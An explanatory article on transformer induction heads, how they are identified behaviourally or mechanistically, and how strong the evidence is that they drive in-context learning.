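# Can the claim that induction heads drive in-context learning be falsified?

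## Induction heads, in-context learning and the 2022 claim

Induction heads are components of transformer language models, the kind of neural network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the token (a word or piece of a word) that the model has just read, and raises the predicted probability of the token that came after it. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic first described these heads in December 2021 in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which analysed the weights of some very small models. Three months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), by a largely overlapping team, suggested that such heads might account for most in-context learning. In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in its prompt to predict later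 text better, with no change to its weights.

Researchers have used both "induction head" and "in-context learning" in more than one sense, and whether any experiment could falsify the 2022 claim depends on which definitions are used.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

At each position in a text, a transformer predicts the next token. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Raising one token's logit while the others stay fixed therefore raises that token's probability. The loss at a position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and 0.1 gives 2.30. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

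Between input and logits, the model keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each position. This running vector is the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and every layer adds its output to it, so later layers can read what earlier ones wrote. A standard layer makes two such additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, write in roughly this form:

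- h′ = h + Attn(h)
- h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer, Attn is the summed output of the layer's attention heads, and MLP is a multi-layer perceptron, a block of artificial neurons. Attention heads move information between positions, while the MLP transforms the information at each position separately.

An attention head has one part that determines which positions it reads from and another that determines what it copies from them. In the first part, the head computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including that one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention its position receives. In the second part, the head computes a value vector at each of these positions, averages the vectors in proportion to the attention, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at the current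 position. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable, so each can be studied without the other. An induction head requires a particular form of both.

### The two-head circuit

Suppose a model is given the sequence A B C A, in which each letter stands for a token, and has to predict the fifth token. The circuit that Elhage and colleagues found in a two-layer model processes this sequence as follows.

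1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before and writes down which token it found there. Position 2 now holds B plus the information "preceded by A". Position 3 holds C, preceded by B, and position 4 holds A, preceded by C.
2. In the second layer, the induction head forms its query at position 4 from the token there, which is A. It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, and not from the tokens themselves. The key at position 2 therefore carries A, the query matches it, and the head attends to position 2.
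3. The head's value at position 2 comes from the token itself, which is B. The head copies B to position 4 and raises its logit, so the model becomes more likely to continue with B.

Induction heads work because the key at each position encodes the token before it. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because one head's output feeds into another head's keys. When the context contains no earlier A, the induction heads in their models attend to the first token and contribute nothing.

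The rule doesn't depend on what A and B are, so it works even on sequences of random tokens. On ordinary text, it can make predictions better or worse. Olsson and colleagues tracked a model's predictions on the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* as induction heads formed during training. The model became much better at completing "The Durs" with "leys", which the paragraph repeats several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

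Even in a small model, the circuit is more complicated than the three-step description. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed into which. The corrected diagram still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, of a different circuit that reaches the same result by shifting a stored position forward by one.

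The circuit needs two layers because one head must record at position 2 that A came before B, and a later head must use that record. In the first layer, the key at position 2 can depend only on the token B and perhaps its position. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so they cannot supply the missing information to each other. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models without MLPs copy more crudely. The heads in these models raise the probability of a token seen earlier, but only where statistics stored in the weights already make that token a plausible successor. A one-layer model may therefore repeat a common pair of words, but it has no general way to copy a pairing that first appears in the prompt.

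Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this into a theorem. In their task, the model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. They consider a text with k bits of data scattered through it and a marker in front of one of them. The marker appears again at the end, so the correct final output is the marked bit. In a one-layer model, the data bits affect the final position only through a few weighted sums, which someone who did not know where the marker stood could write down as a message. Any of the k bits must be recoverable from that message, so it must be at least k bits long. It follows that the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision must grow at least in proportion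 to the length of the text. With two layers, the number of heads and the embedding dimension can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, with the logarithm of the length.

The theorem concerns how the required model size grows with text length, so it does not rule out a wide one-layer model doing the task on short texts. For the one-layer models that Anthropic trained, the simpler point about what a key contains is the better explanation. The theorem is also about a task, not an attention head, and some theorists have used the name "induction head" for the task itself. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformer constructions, formally specifies the induction head as a function from strings to strings.

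### Two measures of in-context learning

The phrase "in-context learning" gained wide attention with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced the model and reported its few-shot accuracy, which is how often it answers correctly when its prompt contains a few worked examples of a task followed by a new item. For example, if each of 100 prompts lists ten countries with their capitals and then names an eleventh country, and the model gives the right capital in 80 of them, its few-shot accuracy is 80%. On the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several, with no change to its weights.

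The other measure, the token-loss difference, requires no tasks. It is the average loss at the 50th token of a context minus the average loss at the 500th, and it measures how much easier later tokens are to predict because the model has more context. If a model averages 2.9 nats at the 50th token and 2.5 at the 500th, the difference is 0.4 nats. This means that the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position, taking a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues call the quantity the "in-context learning score" and subtract in the opposite order, so more learning gives a more negative number. The name token-loss difference and the order used here come from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025).

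Olsson and colleagues knew of both conceptions and chose the second, which they trace to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020). That paper found that, for a model of fixed size, loss falls roughly as a power of the token's position in the context. They say they chose loss by position for its generality, since it captures everything a model picks up from its context and does not depend on which tasks a researcher selects. They concede that it does not isolate any specific behaviour. They also call their choice of the 50th and 500th tokens somewhat arbitrary. The 50th comes late enough for the language and type of document to be clear, the 500th is near the end of a 512-token context, and other choices did not change their conclusions.

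The choice of measure matters because the two change differently with model size. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, the loss difference is below 0.15 nats early in training, then jumps to about 0.4 and stays there, both in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. Large models do predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measurement begins. Brown and colleagues found that few-shot accuracy, by contrast, rises steeply with size, and that the gap between having examples and having none often widens as models grow. Olsson and colleagues expected the general measure to correlate on average with task performance, which is a reasonable guess, but the score itself can't establish it. Yin and Steinhardt later reported that the two measures depend on different heads.

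### What the 2022 paper claimed

Olsson and colleagues hypothesise that induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformer models. More precisely, they propose that large models contain circuits with "the same or similar mechanism" to the induction heads in two-layer models, that these circuits perform a "fuzzy" or "nearest neighbor" version of pattern completion, and that they carry out most of the large models' in-context learning.

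Olsson and colleagues write the fuzzy version as [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* resembles A and B\* resembles B in some internal representation, though the tokens may differ. Their main example is translation. If A\* is an English word and A is its French equivalent, a head could find A\*, look at the next English word, B\*, and make its French equivalent, B, a more likely prediction. The claim therefore covers more than verbatim copying. They used verbatim copying of random tokens to decide which heads to call induction heads, then tried to show that those same heads do more.

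Their evidence came from 34 models, with more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a single head and measured what the model lost. The small models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some with attention alone. The large ones ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The paper grades its own evidence, taking the strongest argument available in each case:

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
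|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"Causal" evidence here comes from intervening on a model, "correlational" evidence from seeing two things appear together, and "mechanistic" evidence from working out how the heads operate. The main hypothesis is in the bottom right-hand cell, where the paper's evidence is weakest.

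Six arguments fill the table:

1. **Co-occurrence.** Induction heads form early in training, in the same short window in which the token-loss difference jumps.
2. **Co-perturbation.** A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts the jump to match.
3. **Ablation.** Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces their in-context learning.
4. **Examples of generality.** Some heads that copy random sequences in a large model also translate or match abstract patterns.
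5. **Mechanistic plausibility.** The circuit known from small models could do more general matching if it worked on more abstract representations.
6. **Continuity.** Small and large models look alike on most of the measurements, so the simplest assumption is that they share a mechanism.

These arguments differ considerably in what they require of an induction head, and only some of them apply to the large models that the hypothesis is about. Olsson and colleagues call the evidence "preliminary and indirect" in their abstract and the case circumstantial in their introduction, and they say that many confounds remain possible. Elsewhere they rate the six lines of evidence together as "relatively strong, though not conclusive". They published at that stage partly because they expected indirect evidence to be common in this kind of research and wanted to normalize reporting it.

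Later papers often drop the hedge. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical study of two-layer transformers, calls it "well known" that in-context learning emerges because of induction heads. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) says Olsson and colleagues argued that the heads are "the primary mechanism", and adds that a later ablation study corroborated the finding. But the ablation study measured performance on language tasks and abstract pattern recognition, while Olsson and colleagues had tied induction heads to a jump in the token-loss difference.

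## Identifying a head by what it does or by how it is built

Anthropic's two papers define induction heads in different ways. Elhage and colleagues worked out a circuit from the weights of a small model. Olsson and colleagues later conceded that this first paper had been "a bit vague" about the definition. Elhage and colleagues had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and used the name for the heads in that cluster. For the 2022 study, Olsson and colleagues defined an induction head purely by what it does on a test sequence.

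A head that passes this test is a behavioural induction head. A mechanistic induction head is one whose weights show that it finds matches using the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The difference matters because Olsson and colleagues identified induction heads in large models by their behaviour, but the 2022 hypothesis is about how the heads are built. The hypothesis is that large models use much the same mechanism as two-layer ones.

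### The behavioural test

The test uses a repeated sequence of random tokens. On this sequence, an induction head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Olsson and colleagues used random tokens because a cruder head can look like an induction head on ordinary text by attending to any earlier token that would fit well next. In random text no token fits better than another, so only the repetition helps predict the next token.

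They computed the prefix-matching score as follows:

1. Draw 25 random tokens, leaving out the most common and the least common ones.
2. Write the sequence four times in a row, with a start-of-sequence token in front.
3. Run the model and record the head's attention pattern, which gives the share of attention that each position pays to itself and to every earlier position.
4. Average the shares that go to tokens directly after an earlier occurrence of the current token.
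5. Do this for ten sequences and average the results.

Later papers often write the sequence only twice, which leaves one correct target per token and a simpler formula. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, give it for a sequence of N tokens:

score = 1/(N − 1) × Σ a(i, i − N + 1), summed over i from N + 1 to 2N − 1

Here a(i, j) is the share of attention that position i pays to position j. Take an invented head reading A B C A B C, so that N is 3. Each row below shows where one position's attention goes:

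| Reading from | 1: A | 2: B | 3: C | 4: A | 5: B | 6: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: A | 1.00 | | | | | |
| 2: B | 0.90 | 0.10 | | | | |
| 3: C | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | | |
| 4: A | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.05 | | |
| 5: B | 0.20 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.05 | |
| 6: C | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At position 4, where A appears for the second time, the head gives 0.80 of its attention to the B that followed the first A. At position 5, it gives 0.60 to the C that followed the first B. Its score is the average, 0.70. The formula leaves out the last row.

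To compute the copying score, Olsson and colleagues ran the model on 25 random tokens and took the vector the head adds to the residual stream. They converted it directly into logits, ignoring any later layers, then subtracted the mean and set negative values to zero. They divided the rise in the attended token's logit by the rise for all tokens in the sample, and rescaled this ratio from its range of 0 to 0.5 to a range of −1 to 1. They mistakenly left out the start-of-sequence token in this test, which gave anomalously low scores to some heads that do match prefixes on real text.

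Heads fall along a continuum on both the prefix-matching and copying scores, though Olsson and colleagues saw a clear subset far above chance. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores, so they attended to the right token but made it less likely. A test of attention alone would count these as induction heads, but the 2022 definition excludes them because it also requires copying.

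### The mechanistic test

In the two-head circuit, the previous-token head passes information about the preceding token to the induction head's keys along a specific path through the weights. Multiplying the matrices along this path gives a matrix, W, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The entry in row x and column y is how much the path adds to the attention score when the current token is x and the token before the attended position is y.

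A head that matches repeated tokens should have large positive entries on the diagonal of W, where x and y are the same token. The sum of the diagonal, called the trace, equals the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Olsson and colleagues therefore call their measure the trace of the QK (query-key) eigenvalues.

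In symbols, for a candidate head h and an earlier head g:

- W(g) = W_Eᵀ · W_QK(h) · W_OV(g) · W_E
- W = Σ p(g) · W(g), summed over all heads g in earlier layers
- trace of W = Σ W(x, x) = Σ λ

The first line, read from right to left, turns a token into a vector (W_E), applies the value and output weights that determine what head g copies (W_OV), and compares the result with the current token's vector using head h's query and key weights (W_QK). The weight p(g) is the average attention that g pays to the previous token on a sample text, so heads that pay little attention to the previous token contribute little. The λ are the eigenvalues.

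Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and the diagonal of W is 5, 4 and 6. The trace is 15, and the head favours matches for every token. But a diagonal of 15, 0 and 0 has the same trace, and that head would match only one token. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar warning about copying, the other half of the circuit. They tested for it by checking whether the eigenvalues of the matrix from attended token to output logits are mostly positive, and noted that such a matrix copies "on average" but may still lower the logits of some attended tokens.

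The trace depends on attention patterns measured on text, through p(g), as well as on the weights. It also covers only one mechanism for the behaviour. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of another in GPT-2, which they call "pointer arithmetic" and which works through the query instead. Given A B C A, a head in an earlier layer attends from position 4 to the first A and copies its position, 1. The induction head adds one to this and attends to position 2, which holds B. Such a head could have a perfect prefix-matching score and a trace near zero. Anthropic's models could not learn this circuit, because they do not store positions in the residual stream.

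### Why Olsson and colleagues chose behaviour

They used a behavioural test because analysing weights and eigenvalues becomes much more complicated in large models with MLPs, and they could not reverse-engineer induction heads in any model that had MLP layers. A behavioural test works on a model of any size. The post *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI* argues more broadly that such tests hold up even when the theory is wrong. For example, people could recognise fire by its heat and colour while they still explained it by phlogiston. However, a behavioural test allows fewer predictions than a correct account of the mechanism, which can help predict how a head will respond to unfamiliar text or what ablating it will do.

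Olsson and colleagues compared the two approaches in their small attention-only models, where the prefix-matching score correlated well with the trace and the copying score correlated well with the eigenvalue test for copying. They report no such comparison for their large models, so the behavioural scores have been validated as a stand-in for the mechanism only in models where the mechanism could already be inspected directly.

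*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) comes closer to such a check in larger models. Many current models represent position by rotating their queries and keys. The paper derives a number, ρ, from the weights, and ρ is low when these rotations have little effect on a head. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with higher induction scores tended to have lower ρ, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. This is evidence from the weights that these heads match content at any distance. But many heads with low ρ are not induction heads, and ρ does not measure whether a head gets its keys from a previous-token head.

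### How well the two-head mechanism fits a small model

Even where researchers can inspect the mechanism, they can ask how much of a head's work it explains. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did so in a comment that Olsson and colleagues published with their paper. Redwood had trained two-layer attention-only models and found the expected pairs of heads. Its researchers replaced a head's real attention pattern with an idealised one and measured how much of the head's contribution survived:

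share recovered = (loss without the head − loss with the idealised head) ÷ (loss without the head − original loss)

Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of its contribution. Restricting the induction head's attention to the first token and exact matches of the form [A][B] … [A] recovered about 65%, and adding longer matches, [A][B][C] … [A][B], recovered another 10%. The previous-token head therefore behaves almost exactly as described, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution depends on attention that neither rule captures.

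Redwood Research later ran a stricter test using *Causal Scrubbing*, a method it had developed for such tests. The method treats an explanation of a model as a claim about which internal activations do not matter. If the claim is right, replacing those activations with ones from an unrelated text should leave the model's performance intact. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies this to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The researchers identified two induction heads from their attention patterns, and measured loss only after tokens for which repetition in the context helps prediction.

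The model's loss on this set was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received an unrelated text, so the heads were worth 0.053. The researchers then tested the standard mechanism in three parts:

- The values come only from the attended token itself: 90% of the 0.053 recovered.
- The keys come only from the previous-token head: 79%.
- The queries come only from the current token: 51%.

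With all three restrictions in force at once, only 35% came back, which puts the loss at about 0.194. Adding detail to the explanation raised the figure step by step:

| What the induction heads may use | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| The standard two-head mechanism only | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with their attention patterns taken from an unrelated text | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
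| Also three first-layer heads, treated as if they always attended to the current token, for queries | 86% |
| Also some exceptions in the previous-token head, for example after "a", "an" and quotation marks | 89% |

The 35% does not contradict the earlier 65%, because the two tests differed. In the first, Redwood idealised only where the induction head attends. In the second, it used a different set of tokens and restricted all the inputs to the head's queries, keys and values. The percentages are also not true fractions, since they can exceed 100 or fall below zero.

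The additions are also mostly refinements of induction, such as matching on more than one token. These heads may therefore still do induction, but the results are strong evidence that the three-step circuit doesn't fully explain how. Redwood asked some of the researchers who wrote the induction heads paper to guess the figure in advance, and their answers were roughly right.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found similar evidence in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, as it processed prose. A token that followed a two-token match received more than twice as much attention as one that followed a single-token match, and a token that followed a three-token match received even more.

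### Variengien's argument that the concept drifted

In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, Alexandre Variengien writes that many texts introduce induction heads as the circuit from the 2021 paper, then say that the heads matter because they may account for most in-context learning, a claim from the 2022 paper. The first statement uses the mechanistic definition and the second the behavioural one. This is construct drift, in which what a term covers changes but the claims made with it stay the same. Variengien, who had spent six months on interpretability research at Redwood, had met many people who wrongly believed that researchers had worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models.

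Variengien attributes the confusion to how people cite the papers, and notes that Anthropic did not claim to have explained individual heads in large models. That is fair, since Olsson and colleagues state their definition openly, but their hypothesis about a shared mechanism encourages the same confusion.

According to Variengien, every mechanistic induction head is also a behavioural one, but the reverse does not hold. In large models, the same behaviour may come from more heads, or from different ones. Because the two-head mechanism is already an incomplete explanation in a two-layer model, Variengien thinks it "overly optimistic" to explain a head in layer 28 of a 10-billion-parameter model from its activity on random tokens.

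The random text itself may make the test misleading. Variengien suspects that some heads use many kinds of cues in natural text but fall back on induction when repetition is the only cue, as it is in random tokens. The test would then record only the fallback. One example comes from research on how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to". The answer is "Anna", the name that appears only once. Four of the heads involved rank in the top 10% on both behavioural scores. Yet the original study of this circuit classed only two of them as induction heads. It classed the other two as "name movers", which copy the answer into the output. In this task, the two induction heads affect the output mainly by passing information through another set of heads, which steers the name movers.

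*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* gives some evidence for the test. Its prefix-matching scores had a similar distribution across heads on random sequences and on well-formed prompts, so heads that matched strongly on random text also did so on meaningful input. But a head that matches prefixes in both settings can also do other things, especially when the text gives it the opportunity. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that induction heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model differ when a token has had several different successors. Some heads attend to the latest successor, some to the first, and the attention of others depends on what came before the repeated token. The standard test cannot detect these differences because each random token always has the same successor.

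The test may also miss heads that matter. In a reply to a comment on the post, Variengien described an experiment on GPT-2 small that replaced the distant part of a head's context with text from another document and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads depended heavily on distant context but scored low as induction heads. It was unclear what these heads do. They might perform a kind of induction that random tokens fail to trigger, in which case the behavioural score undercounts induction heads. Or they might use context in a way unrelated to induction, in which case the score correctly excludes them, and they may compete with induction heads as an explanation of in-context learning.

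### Scores and cut-offs since 2022

Most recent papers still test heads on repeated tokens, but they change what they score and how high a head must score to count as an induction head. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) and *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measure only attention, as do Bajaj and colleagues. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also requires copying.

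| Work | Test sequence | Scores used | Heads that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | 25 random tokens, four times | Prefix matching and copying | A continuum |
| *What Survives the Reset* | Random tokens, repeated | Prefix matching | Those above 0.3 |
| *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes* | 50 random tokens, twice | Prefix matching | Those before the bend in the ranked scores; always above 0.3, never below 0.1 |
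| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common tokens, twice | Prefix matching | The top 1 to 300, for successive ablations |
| *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* | Prompts with worked examples | Prefix matching | The top 50 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement* | Random tokens, repeated | Prefix matching and copying | The top 5% on both |

These choices can greatly change how many heads count as induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms* finds 7 among the 1,024 heads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Bajaj and colleagues report an average score of 0.31 for the same model, with most heads scoring alike, so a cut-off of 0.3 would class roughly half its heads as induction heads. That average is surprisingly high, since a head that spread its attention evenly over more than a thousand positions would score below 0.001.

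Dropping the copying score also has a large effect. About 51 of Llama's heads rank in the top 5% on each score, but only 7 do so on both, so about 44 of the best prefix matchers fail the copying test. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces heads to the training examples that produced them, likewise found that a probe based only on prefix matching did worse than one that included the head's output.

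A strict rule provides weak evidence that a head is *not* an induction head, because most heads fail it. *Tracing mechanisms* reports that none of ten "opinion heads", which respond to a user's stated view, meets its rule. But only 7 heads in the whole model do, so ten heads picked at random would include none of them about 93% of the time.

Some recent papers infer a mechanism from behaviour without testing for it. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) confirms the two-head structure in a small trained model and describes it as the structure "found in practice in large language models". *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) scores heads on short children's stories, finds previous-token heads in layers 1 to 5 and all five induction heads in layer 12, and infers a pipeline from the first group to the second. The mechanism requires that order, but the order alone does not show that the later heads use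 the earlier heads' output. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* describes prefix matching plus copying as the mechanistic way to identify a head, although these two properties make up the behavioural definition. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context* is more careful, saying that its identification "stays behavioral" because the study ablated no heads.

Reference works from 2026 also present induction heads as a circuit. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) introduces them under the heading "The Prototypical Circuit". Barez and colleagues devote a section to the general difference between behavioural and mechanistic understanding. But in their history of the field, they cite the 2022 paper, which defines induction heads by their behaviour, as an example of circuit research spreading to language models.

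## Which of the six original arguments rest on behaviour alone

Olsson and colleagues' six arguments depend on the behavioural scores to very different degrees. The experiment that changed the architecture needs no head scores, while the examples of abstract behaviour would be no evidence for the claim without them.

The arguments also rely on different models. Most of the evidence comes from twelve small models and six "full-scale" ones, and the researchers studied the small ones in far more detail. The other 16 of the 34 models are twelve more small ones trained only on books and four used in the architecture experiment. In the table, a snapshot is a copy of a model saved partway through training.

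| | Small models | Full-scale models |
|---|---|---|
| Number of models | 12 | 6 |
| Layers | 1 to 6 | 4 to 40 |
| Snapshots per model | 200 | 14 or 15 |
| Snapshots in the window where in-context learning jumps | 40 to 50 | 1 at most |
| Heads plotted | All | Up to 100 per model |
| Weight-based scores plotted | Yes | No |
| Heads removed to test their effect | Every head | None |

### Timing during training

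Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference and the heads' prefix-matching scores on each snapshot. In models with two or more layers, the difference jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, which is 1–2% of the way through for the large models. They call this transition a phase change. Over 75% of the final in-context learning forms in the window, though they warn that it would be naive to credit induction heads with all of it.

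Three other things change in the same window:

- The training loss, which otherwise falls more and more slowly, briefly falls faster and leaves a small bump in the curve.
- The model starts to benefit from longer contexts. Before the window, loss largely stops improving around the 50th token of a text. Afterwards it keeps falling past that point.
- The model's predictions start to change in a new direction. The researchers recorded every snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, then used principal component analysis to plot these lists of losses in two dimensions. The path from one snapshot to the next turns sharply.

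One-layer models show none of these changes and never form induction heads.

Without behavioural scores to classify heads, the data would still show that models with at least two layers suddenly learn to make much better use of distant text. But the only link to induction heads would be that the two-head circuit also needs two layers.

In the small models, the weights can partly replace the behavioural scores. Olsson and colleagues plotted the trace of each head's QK eigenvalues over training, and in small attention-only models this trace correlates well with the prefix-matching score. The co-occurrence could therefore probably be shown in those models from the weights alone. In small models with MLPs, the trace is less reliable because it ignores any route through the MLPs.

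*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) provides a cleaner weight-based test, using a minimal transformer trained on an artificial in-context learning task. The researchers described the model's weights with 19 numbers and tracked them during training. Only three grew large, and the loss dropped as they grew. Together, these three implement an induction head. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, training followed a very similar course, and the head emerged slightly sooner. This is good evidence that forming the induction head drives the drop in loss, although the task is far simpler than predicting ordinary text.

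The evidence on timing is sparse for the full-scale models because each snapshot comes after about twice as many training steps as the one before. In the four smaller full-scale models, the snapshots are at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one falls in the window. If induction heads formed a billion tokens before or after in-context learning improved, both changes could still appear between the same two snapshots. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence is weaker evidence with so few snapshots.

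A change in the training schedule could also have caused all of these changes at once. The researchers considered this and found no scheduled change that matched the window. Some doubt remains, because they place the small models' phase change at 1 to 3 billion tokens, and the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. However, the jump also appeared in the models trained only on books, and the architecture experiment changed its timing without changing the schedule. The researchers trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order.

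An abrupt jump can come from heads that change gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more induction-like, and their contributions added up to a sharp transition. The timing of a jump is therefore weak evidence of which heads caused it.

It is also a poor guide to what happens later in training. The token-loss difference stays near 0.4 nats, but the model's predictions at the 50th token continue to improve. Gaining another 0.4 nats from a better starting point is probably harder and may require other mechanisms. Olsson and colleagues therefore consider the case for induction heads stronger at the phase change than at the end of training. Later work supports this view. *Position* (2026), which argues for more research on training dynamics, cites evidence that some in-context learning occurs only early in training, and that models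 rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found no consistent upward or downward relation between when induction heads emerge and a model's final loss.

### The smeared-key experiment

Because co-occurrence can't establish a cause, Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. The "smeared key" architecture does the job of the previous-token head directly, by mixing each key with the key before it:

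k′(j) = σ(α) · k(j) + (1 − σ(α)) · k(j − 1)

Here k(j) is a head's ordinary key at position j, and k′(j) is the key it uses instead. Each head learns a number α during training, and the function σ converts α to a value between 0 and 1. When this value is 1, the head uses its ordinary keys, and when it is 0, each key describes only the previous token. The first token always keeps its ordinary key.

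Take an invented head with σ(α) = 0.2, reading the sequence S A B C A, where S marks the start of the text. Suppose that a token's query scores 10 against the key of the same token and 0 against any other key. At the final A, the scores are:

| Position | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1: S | k(S) | 0 |
| 2: A | 0.2 k(A) + 0.8 k(S) | 2 |
| 3: B | 0.2 k(B) + 0.8 k(A) | **8** |
| 4: C | 0.2 k(C) + 0.8 k(B) | 0 |
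| 5: A | 0.2 k(A) + 0.8 k(C) | 2 |

After the softmax, B receives over 99% of the attention. The formula changes only the keys, so the head's value at position 3 still encodes B. With this change, the head can copy B, and a single layer is enough for induction.

Olsson and colleagues reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might do so earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major contributors, some of the improvement might come early and the rest at the usual time. This is one of the few places where they describe a result that would have counted against the strong version of their claim. The one-layer model did develop in-context learning, which an ordinary one-layer model hardly does, and the two-layer model developed it earlier than its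 control.

This result requires no head scores, since it compares only when in-context learning appears. Smeared keys change whether and when the circuit can form, so the result can also show whether the circuit's formation caused the ability to develop. Barez and colleagues point out that ablation can't show this, because removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it at that point.

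But smeared keys give every head access to the previous token, which a head could use for induction or for something else, such as recognising the second word of a familiar phrase. The experiment therefore shows only that easy access to the previous token is enough to produce the jump. Showing that the modified models use this access for induction requires head scores or an analysis of their weights. Induction is the most likely use, given how much it helps on repeated text, but Olsson and colleagues go beyond what the experiment shows when they conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for greatly increased in-context learning.

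The experiment is also small, with only a one-layer and a two-layer model with smeared keys, each with an ordinary control. The researchers mention an effect in "two-layer and larger models" in the main text, but they write in their description of the models that they present only these two sizes. They still grade the experiment as weak evidence about large models, a grade that depends entirely on extrapolation because the experiment included no large model.

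### Removing heads one at a time

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their strongest evidence where they have it. They removed every head of the small models in turn, using a two-step procedure:

1. Run the model normally and save the attention pattern of every head.
2. Run it again with one head's output set to zero, and force all the other heads to use their saved patterns.

Freezing the patterns makes the results easier to interpret, particularly in attention-only models. In these models, apart from a rescaling step, the logits are a sum:

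logits = direct path + contributions of the attention heads

The direct path depends only on the current token and can't use earlier text, so all in-context learning must come from the attention heads. With the attention patterns frozen, removing a head subtracts every term that involves it.

If the researchers remove the previous-token head from the two-head circuit, the induction head should lose the information it uses to find the right token. But the second run reuses its saved attention pattern, so it still attends to that token and copies it. These ablations can therefore show that a model needs its induction heads, but not that those heads need a previous-token head. The researchers also ran full ablations, in which the patterns could change, but their main results use frozen patterns.

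They measured two effects of removing each head. One is the change in the token-loss difference. The other is how far the removal reverses the phase change as a whole, which they calculated from the losses on the same 10,000 tokens:

score = (L without the head − L) · (L after − L before) ÷ ‖L after − L before‖

Each L is a list of 10,000 losses. The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results, and the double bars give the length of a list as a vector. "Before" and "after" refer to the phase change. A negative score means removing the head undoes some of the change.

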